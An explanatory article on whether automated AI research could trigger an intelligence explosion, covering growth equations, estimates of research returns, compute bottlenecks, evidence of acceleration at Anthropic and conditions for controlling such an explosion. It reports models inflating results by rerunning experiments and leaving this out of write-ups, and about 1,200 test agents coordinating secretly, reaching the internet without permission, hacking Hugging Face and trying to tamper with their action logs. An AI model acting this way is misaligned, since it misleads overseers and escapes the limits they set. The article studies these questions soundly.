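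Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18. The two AIs need three months to write six papers, and the four AIs need four and a half months to write 18. The workforce keeps doubling, but each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows. Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before. The two AIs finish in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. All the doublings, including the first, fit into eight months, however many there are.

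Ideas get harder to find in both versions. The outcome depends on whether the number of papers needed for each doubling grows faster than the number of AIs writing them.

### The equation

Chan and colleagues use an equation that economists developed to describe technological progress in general:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers contribute when they work at the same time, as it did for teams of agents, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a research staff of fixed size can improve the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the same staff adds the same absolute amount each year, so the percentage improvement shrinks as the software gets better.

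While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation, it grows with the software itself, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many agents on the same chips. E is then proportional to A. Writing E = kA, where k is a constant, turns the equation into

dA/dt = k^λ × A^(1 + λ − β).

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k^λ × A^(λ − β). The returns to research effort are r = λ/β. As the software improves, the growth rate rises if r is above 1 (λ is greater than β), stays constant if r is exactly 1, and falls if r is below 1. An r of 1.5 means that doubling the total amount of research ever done on the software doubles its quality one and a half times, a 2.8-fold improvement.

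The equation also implies that each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table below shows the doubling times for three values of r, with λ set to 1 and a first doubling of four months.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Improvement after 12 months | Improvement after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.8 months | 8 months | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 8-fold | 23-fold |
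| 1.5 | 3.2 months | 1.6 months | 18-fold | 2,700-fold |

After a year, the three cases are still within a factor of three of one another. Six months later, the case with r at 1.5 is more than a hundred times ahead of the others, and soon after the 19th month the formula gives infinity, which no real process could reach. Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as the software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

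Progress could still be fast even if it fizzles. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the software's first doubling takes one month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but the software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. They think this is roughly comparable to a year of current AI progress, including the gains from new hardware. In their case, the improvement would happen without new hardware, at a time when AI could already do all of the research.

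### How large is r?

Nobody can measure r for a fully automated laboratory, so researchers estimate it from human research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, counted published papers in three fields of AI as a measure of research effort and compared their growth with estimates of how fast each field's software had improved. In language models, for example, researchers can measure improvement by how much less compute it takes to train a model to a given level of performance.

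The central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate is 1.89 for language models, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21, and 1.26 for computer vision, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, has the widest interval, from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* had earlier looked at other kinds of software. Eth and Davidson list central estimates from that line of work ranging from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Developing either kind of program is not very similar to developing a language model.

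Ho and Whitfill do not put much trust in their own numbers. A count of language papers, for instance, leaves out the computer vision researchers whose work inspired the residual connections used in language models. Including all the related research could raise r. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the AI companies, so a slower rise in effort would then account for the same progress.

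They tried a second method, based on OpenAI's growth since late 2022. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency across the industry improved about threefold. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute makes up two-thirds of the research input. If staff make up the other third, these figures put r at about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1.

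Chan and colleagues use the paper counts to estimate how fast progress could accelerate. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the pace under human researchers. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

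Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if an expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's systems. The starting point is cautious, because so many new researchers ought to shorten even the first doubling. Eth and Davidson guess that the first doubling might take only a month or two.

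The value of λ, 1.40, is much less cautious. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress. Most models rule this out by assuming that λ is at most 1, and Ord's estimate for teams of agents was only about 0.5 to 0.7. The figure may be high partly because compute grew alongside the number of researchers, which would have made each of them look more productive. If λ is instead 0.6 and r stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about three years, so forecasters who agree on r could still differ by a factor of two on how long governments would have to respond.

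Eth and Davidson started with a best guess for r of 1 to 4, partly because the historical data leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run. They then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips. In a footnote, they put the probability of a software-driven explosion at 30% to 60%, if hardware stayed constant and nobody intervened to prevent it.

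In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden ran a model of such an explosion many times, varying its uncertain inputs. About 60% of the runs compressed at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20% compressed at least ten. The results depend heavily on how much further efficiency can improve. Davidson and Houlden assumed another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, a range they acknowledge involves a lot of guesswork.

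### Would the agents have enough chips for experiments?

More agents have more ideas to test, but with a fixed stock of chips, the computing available for experiments doesn't grow with them.

Ho and Whitfill show that if compute accounts for two-thirds of the research input and can't grow, only the remaining third benefits from the extra agents. This cuts the effective value of r to a third of the original estimate, or 0.63 for language models and 0.42 for computer vision. All of their estimates fall below 1, so progress would fizzle. If experiments and researchers could not replace each other at all, no value of r would be high enough to prevent this.

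Their calculation lets extra thinking make up for some of the missing experiments without limit. Another common formula sets a limit. It combines research labour L and compute for experiments K, both measured relative to today's levels, as

(½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ).

A negative ρ means that neither input can fully replace the other. If ρ is −0.2 and K stays at 1, adding more and more labour shrinks the first term towards zero, and the total approaches 2^5, or 32. Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* similarly reports that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs could raise the pace of software progress only about 30-fold. A limit like this would stop progress from accelerating for ever, but at the 30-fold pace a year's progress would still take only about 12 days.

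Agents might also need fewer or smaller experiments than people. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Agents with plenty of time to think could fix bugs before starting an experiment, stop it as soon as the result is clear and study every result in depth. More efficient software would also reduce the compute each experiment needs.

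But this last saving doesn't help if the experiments have to grow along with the leading models. Suppose a useful test needs 1% of the compute of a full training run. If software becomes ten times as efficient and the company uses the gain to train a model that would once have needed ten times as much compute, a test at 1% of the new scale takes as many chips as before. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites the analysis in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, which suggests that a software-driven explosion would be impossible under these conditions.

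Some evidence suggests that the experiments do have to grow. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and confirm. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but only small gains in little ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* summarises work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older models with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale and only a factor of 2.6 was independent of scale.

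This is the strongest reason to doubt the estimates of r above 1, because they all come from a period when compute was growing quickly. Ho and Whitfill suggest two direct tests. A laboratory could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group discovers, or it could check how often improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. The second test would need enough compute for a leading training run, which few organisations have.

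### Data, stubborn tasks and training time

Better models may also need more data than people have written. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 there will be too little internet text to sustain even the current pace of progress. Developers have partly got around this in mathematics and coding by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. This method suits AI research well, because an agent can change a training recipe and quickly see whether the score improves. It suits biology poorly, because feedback may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. An explosion could therefore produce systems that are extremely good at AI research, mathematics and coding long before they are as good at medicine.

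If AI couldn't do some research tasks, people would still be the bottleneck, though they would have more time for those tasks. Eth and Davidson point out that if AI could do 95% of the tasks, human researchers could put 20 times as much effort into the other 5%.

World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the threshold for explosive growth at only 13% of tasks automated, under a formula in which slow tasks never hold back the total. The article calls that formula too simple because bottlenecks are an important part of the economics of AI. It finds that explosive growth is possible even with bottlenecks if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough, which leaves open how fast AI is taking over research tasks.

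Training a leading model takes three months or more, which would also slow the loop. The agents could make smaller improvements to the existing model in the meantime, and they could make each training run shorter than the last. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each took 75% as long, they would fit into eight months. The company would have to use part of every efficiency gain to shorten training, which would leave less for better models. Davidson and Houlden ran a version of their model that included this tradeoff, and their overall conclusion still held.

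METR's researchers considered most of these obstacles and did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Why progress can't become infinitely fast

The equation gives infinity because it treats improvement as continuous. Each tiny gain immediately helps produce the next, with no time needed to train a new model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) instead models improvement as separate rounds. The generation time is how long one round takes, from one AI system to the better one it helps build.

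If each round of self-improvement takes at least a day, at most 365 rounds fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so the total after a year is also finite. Progress could reach infinity by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds happened before then, which would require the time per round to fall towards zero.

The time each round of improvement takes would also have to fall quickly enough. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a quarter of a year, and so on, infinitely many rounds would fit into two years. If the rounds instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year, and so on, the total time grows without limit. Infinitely many rounds could then never be finished by any date, even though the time per round still shrinks towards zero.

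Surprisingly, the size of each improvement hardly affects whether capability reaches infinity in a finite time. If the rounds of improvement shorten fast enough, adding the same fixed amount each time is enough. But no improvement is large enough if the rounds stay the same length, so even a system that squared its ability every month would grow very quickly without ever reaching infinity.

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff described an early example, which Ord retells. Suppose AI could do all the work needed to double the speed of computers, and the first doubling took two years. The AI would then run twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year and the one after that six months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. Real chips could not improve this quickly, because each new generation also needs factories, money and increasingly difficult research.

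Ord thinks every loop of this kind has a minimum length. An agent might redesign its own harness in seconds, but it would soon run out of useful changes. Better training methods take months to show results, and developing a replacement for the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Ord therefore expects an explosion to go through several phases. Growth would first be exponential at the pace of human research, then accelerate as agents shortened each round. Once the rounds were as short as possible, growth could settle into a much faster exponential, and would finally level off as the systems approached some limit to their ability.

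This doesn't rule out the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculate. At ten times today's pace, software would double about every two weeks. If a new model still took three months to train, each generation would have to be about a hundred times as good as the last, unless the agents found most of their improvements between training runs or made the runs much shorter. Ord adds that progress can be dangerous without accelerating, because a constant tenfold speed-up would bring ten years of progress every year.

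### Cheaper models and more capable models

The equation has only one measure of software quality, but software can improve in two different ways. A developer can make a model need less computation, so that the same chips support more agents, or make it able to do things that earlier models could not. Setting E proportional to A treats the two as interchangeable. Ord observes that such equations mostly describe an explosion in the amount of labour, not in intelligence. Ho and Whitfill make the same point by arguing that even an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely write a coherent page, would hardly change the world.

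*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research group GovAI, distinguishes efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing produces on tasks AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Tadepalli shows that an explosion needs both to improve fast enough, and that extra progress in one can't make up for too little in the other.

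Improving efficiency alone soon stops helping, because the people who do the remaining tasks limit the pace, just as they do for large teams of agents. Improving capability alone also falls short. Suppose a company raises the share of tasks its agents can do from 90% to 99%, but each agent needs as much computing power as before. People have much less left to do, but the same chips run the same number of agents, which now have more kinds of work to do. Without more agents, the company can't keep up as new ideas get harder to find.

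Each kind of progress therefore has its own version of r, and both have to be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research labour, both measured on a logarithmic scale. The computing needed for a fixed task has been falling about 2.5-fold a year, and the number of researchers has been growing about 2.4-fold, which gives a ratio of 1.07. Each doubling of research effort has therefore made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to keep the loop going.

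Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so estimating capability takes more steps. METR measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would take. Since 2023, that length has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software and the rest to more training compute. Based on the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still do. If people did 10% of the work before a doubling, they would do 4% after it. The resulting return is 3.45, well above 1.

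Both estimates are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew values for the inputs 200,000 times and checked both conditions in each draw.

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of progress fast enough for an explosion | 49% |
| Only capability fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency fast enough | 7% |
| Neither fast enough | 7% |

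Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and including it might lower the chance. But the model treats an AI that is better than the best human researcher at a task as only a more efficient worker. If such an AI had ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would ever have, progress could be faster than the model allows.

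A clearer result is that efficiency is more likely than capability to hold back an explosion, because it had the lower return in 80% of the draws. This is easy to miss because new abilities get far more attention than lower running costs. A developer could release a more impressive model every few months and still not be close to an explosion if each one cost as much to run as the last.

The rate of efficiency progress is also the input researchers know least about. Learning it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while learning all five other inputs together would remove only 24%. The return on efficiency drops to about 0.1 if we count only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale, and rises to about 1.9 if we instead assume, as recent prices imply, that the cost of a given ability falls fivefold each year.

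## Has AI progress begun to accelerate?

AI progress has probably begun to accelerate, at least at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined the company for 11 weeks between August and October 2026 and estimated that its models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes most of the gain to AI itself. But the estimate has a wide range, and Anthropic kept most of the key evidence private. A single doubling of the pace also doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating, as the equations predict it will if r is above 1.

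### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic has published two measures of how much of the company's work Claude does. The simpler one is Claude's share of merged code, which is code the company has accepted into its shared codebase. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, that share was more than 80% as of May 2026, up from low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025. The measure excludes drafts that nobody used, but it gives a thousand lines of routine tests far more weight than a ten-line change that makes training faster.

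Anthropic introduced the other measure, a share of research and development work, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, which had listed more than sixty tasks involved in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI could automate it. At level 0, people work without AI. At level 4, AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises. At level 5, AI does the task without any human involvement.

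*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories, with 378 in the most detailed tier. Claude investigated how staff did these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The share of work at level 4 was below 1% in February and 26% by August. Chan and colleagues put it at 1% in March. By August, more than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, but none was at level 5.

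A model that grades its own contribution may overrate it, but a constant bias could hardly explain a rise from 1% to 26%. The cut-off between levels matters more. If Claude was already doing much of the work on many kinds of task but needed frequent guidance, a modest improvement could have moved many of them to level 4 within months.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days, according to Chan and colleagues. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes a less specific claim from Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, that humanity is "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Google is backing Discovery Loop, a start-up that aims to automate machine-learning research. Its founders include Jeff Dean, who is leaving his post as Google's chief scientist.

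People still make the main decisions at all these companies. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, describes agents that write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments. In some projects, they also propose and test ideas. But people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

### Why a larger share doesn't mean faster progress

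If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did all of that work instantly, the other 74% would limit the company to about 1.35 times its old pace, by Amdahl's law. AI also helps with much of that 74%, so the gain could be larger, but the 26% isn't enough to calculate how much larger.

Companies are also likely to automate the easier tasks first. Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, point out that even a hundredfold speed-up on those tasks would speed up overall progress only a little if the hard ones were not automated. Narayanan expects people to keep doing the work that falls between tasks, because a company can hand over to AI only what it can specify. He cites software engineering as a precedent. Many teams now let AI write nearly all their code, but they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much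 users have gained.

Some of the additional work is also less valuable than the work people did before. In an earlier Anthropic staff survey, 27% of the work people did with Claude was on tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building convenient but unnecessary data dashboards. A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but HotHardware notes that Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

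Staff surveys are meant to measure productivity directly, but METR (2026) found that the survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. METR's earlier trial with programmers had also shown that people are poor judges of their own speed.

Even an accurate survey of researchers' productivity wouldn't settle how much faster progress has become. Progress depends on experiments as well as labour, so making researchers four times as productive doesn't make progress four times as fast. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take about ten times the boost it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this would mean a boost of roughly 40-fold, if the fourfold figure measures how much faster people work. The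 essay guesses that a fivefold boost would be enough to double the pace, and puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's model at about eightfold. Depending on which estimate is right, the same survey result could mean that the pace has almost doubled or has barely changed.

### Do the trends bend upwards in 2026?

A more direct approach is to measure how quickly models improve. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. In METR's tests, the length of the tasks that models could complete also began to grow 40% faster in October 2024.

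Progress did accelerate in 2024, but AI systems doing research contributed little to the acceleration. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, could manage tasks of only about four minutes, so it was of little use for running a research project. The best explanation is that developers introduced reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning.

The index may have started rising faster again in 2026. Anthropic calculates its own version, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines the jump of roughly 8 points in the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Such a gain had previously taken about six months. If the faster trend begins with Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times as fast. If it begins one model later, the new rate is 67.4 points a year, 4.28 times as fast as before. The estimate more than doubles when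 the starting point moves by one model, so it depends too heavily on Mythos Preview.

Later scores point to a smaller change. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro 154 points in November 2025 and Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 a year later. That 20-point gain is about 1.3 times the yearly gain Anthropic had measured before the jump. Epoch AI updated its method in the meantime, but the update changed recent models' scores by only about a point on average. Stewart reports that Fable 5.2 is above the trend for reasoning models but cautions that it is a single data point.

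The length of tasks AI can complete grew very fast, but the growth did not clearly speed up in 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR updated its tests in early 2026, puts the growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The Decoder reports Anthropic's figure of a doubling every four months, or eightfold a year. In The Decoder's examples, growth was slower in the second year. Claude went from four-minute tasks in March 2024 to tasks of an hour and a half a year later, a 22-fold increase, and then to 12-hour tasks with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, an eightfold increase over about the same time.

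Two months after Opus 4.6, METR found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. A doubling every four months would have produced a figure of 17 hours. But METR said 16 hours was near the limit of what its tests could measure, so a sharp acceleration could have begun in spring 2026 without appearing in the results.

Revenue has no such ceiling, but total revenue can accelerate even if no company starts growing faster. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share grew. For example, if one company has $90 million in revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year while another has $10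 million and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had much better access than other outsiders. It saw performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. That is almost entirely after the 2024 acceleration, so METR was looking for a second one.

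METR's estimate of the pace of AI progress ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from developers other than Anthropic. One possible reason is that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which would make its models improve faster than the industry's best models.

| Measure | When the pace changed | New pace as a multiple of the old |
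|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, best score | April 2024 | 1.9 |
| METR's task length | October 2024 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's version of the index | with Opus 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's version of the index | with Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| METR's estimate for Anthropic | after October 2025 | about 2 |
| The same, including other developers' models | after October 2025 | 1.4 |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, which alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the previous one. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, though, so progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

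Readers cannot check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help competitors. According to METR, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's public account was more cautious than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that the pace was 1.97 times what it had been.

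The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. The policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, if AI plausibly caused the increase. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in November that it might soon meet this definition. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

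### Can agents do a whole research project?

The results of the best public test are much less impressive. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a new training technique without help. Human researchers had already published a good one, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, but the two models in the main test had never seen it. Each model had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access.

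By a generous measure, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's improvement, but its method also made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the two methods after similar amounts of time and excluded gains from rerunning near-identical experiments, the figure was 15%. Even that improvement seemed to come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models overstated their results by repeating training runs until random variation produced a higher score, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its write-up. A person would have to check every result from an AI researcher that did this, which would use up much of the time saved.

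Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper did better but still could not match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method without acknowledging it, while Fable 5.1 tried the method but abandoned it after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out an idea remains difficult for models even when they do not have to come up with it.

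The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a more favourable result from Anthropic in April 2026. Nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended AI safety problem for a combined 800 hours and closed 97% of a performance gap. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents worked about ten times as many hours as the people, but they were not especially expensive, at $18,000 for computing.

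The two experiments used very different standards. Anthropic compared its agents with what two people could do in a week, while Epoch AI compared its models with a successful published paper. Most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fall short of Epoch AI's standard too. Epoch AI also tested only one problem, and models have improved since.

Neither result conflicts with a doubled pace at Anthropic, because agents can speed up research without completing a project alone. If a person has the idea and an agent runs the experiments, the person can test more ideas. Choosing what to try next is harder to hand over, but Claude has been improving at that too. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

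### Will the acceleration continue?

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) argues that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. If Naam's measure of strength works like r, today's r would be between 0.1 and 0.2. That is well below even the estimates Ho and Whitfill got by assuming compute could not grow.

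Naam argues that better AI may be necessary just to prevent progress from slowing, because companies have had to increase their spending exponentially to keep up the current pace and ideas keep getting harder to find. He also sees sharp diminishing returns behind the most impressive figures, such as OpenAI's enormous growth in token use. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and admits that he could be underestimating it, as other forecasters have.

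Naam's September essay reported no sign of acceleration, but METR found one at Anthropic six weeks later. The essay's larger argument still holds, because AI assistance can double the pace of research without starting a self-sustaining loop. If AI doubles the speed of research this year and again only doubles it next year, progress is fast but no longer accelerating. For the loop to sustain itself, the speedup has to keep growing, to threefold and then fourfold, and at some point it has to do so without ever more spending on chips.

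Cotra and Mowshowitz think AI progress may have begun to accelerate. Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz gives a similar date for AI that fully automates its own research, though he allows that METR's estimate could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. These extrapolations rely heavily on one year of data from one company.

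In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, agrees with the sceptics that today's models lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive. He calls it naive to think GPT-6 could automate all office work. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that this is the right debate to have. He had already argued, when he published Naam's essay, that AI would be far beyond people in most respects by 2040 with or without an explosion.

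Researchers were divided before the 2026 evidence appeared. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

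Far fewer were confident of an explosion. Sixteen had technical doubts, most often about limited compute, but only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder.

Most researchers at the frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research, whereas academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that people who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics noted that the companies have to impress investors. Each group therefore has reasons besides the evidence to hold its view.

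The sample can't show how common these views are. The study invited 182 people, found mainly through papers and workshops on related subjects and through personal contacts, and 25 took part. People who take the idea seriously were probably more likely to accept.

Some of the interviewees' predictions can now be tested. One company researcher guessed that models were about five doublings away from 40-hour tasks, which would have taken until spring 2027 at a doubling every four months. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, little more than one doubling short of 40. A doctoral student expected a different milestone within one or two years, an AI that proposes a new approach to the later stages of training and shows that it works on a large model. In Epoch AI's experiment about a year later, the models failed at an easier version of this.

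## What would make a capability explosion a controlled one?

A capability explosion counts as controlled if people can see what is happening, keep the AI systems to their assigned aims, change the pace, stop the process and undo mistakes. Slowness would not guarantee control, and a fast explosion could in principle meet all five conditions. In 2026 people could do only some of these things, and mostly within one company at a time.

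### From a detonation to a reactor

Good's 1965 argument included the condition that the machine be docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. Two years later, Bostrom asked in *Superintelligence* how anyone could achieve a "controlled detonation".

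Controlling a capability explosion could mean setting its starting conditions or intervening while it is under way. A demolition crew has only the first kind of control, because it decides where to put the charges but can't steer the blast once it starts. Bostrom had a similar kind in mind when he asked whether people could design the first self-improving system, or the conditions around it, in a way that let them survive what followed. The operators of a nuclear reactor have the second kind, because they can adjust the reaction or shut it down while it runs.

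Recent writers rarely use the phrase "controlled explosion", but most have something like the reactor in mind. Chan and colleagues want governments to "steer and constrain" an intelligence explosion. They expect it to involve a rapid series of decisions to train and use better systems, and each decision would be a chance to intervene. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander describes a scenario in which the world is heading for a "poorly-controlled intelligence explosion" and then changes course. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which produced the plan, told Rodriguez and Cox that he doesn't want intelligence explosions at all and would prefer AI research to continue at a more regular pace, with some progress every year.

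### Five conditions

Someone outside the research team can detect an explosion only if they know how much of the work AI is doing and how fast the models are improving. METR learned this about Anthropic, but the public got a heavily redacted report. Chan and colleagues note that companies use new systems internally before anyone else does, and that current reporting laws either don't properly cover this use or don't specify what to report. One test is how long an auditor would take to notice that the pace of improvement had doubled. METR examined Anthropic for 11 weeks before concluding that the pace had probably doubled.

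The systems also have to pursue the aims people gave them. In July 2026 OpenAI assigned security tests to about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately. Chan and colleagues report that agents instead coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

Changing the pace is easiest for a company acting alone. Anthropic's chief executive argued in September that the industry should slow down so that risk prevention can keep up (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks (Landymore 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, but neither step slows its rivals.

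Stopping is harder than slowing down because the order has to reach every copy. A company can switch off its own data centre, but not a copy that someone has stolen or that has spread to other people's computers. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments work with data centre operators on ways to pause particular AI research jobs. A company could also run a drill in which it orders all its research agents to stop and checks whether any are still running.

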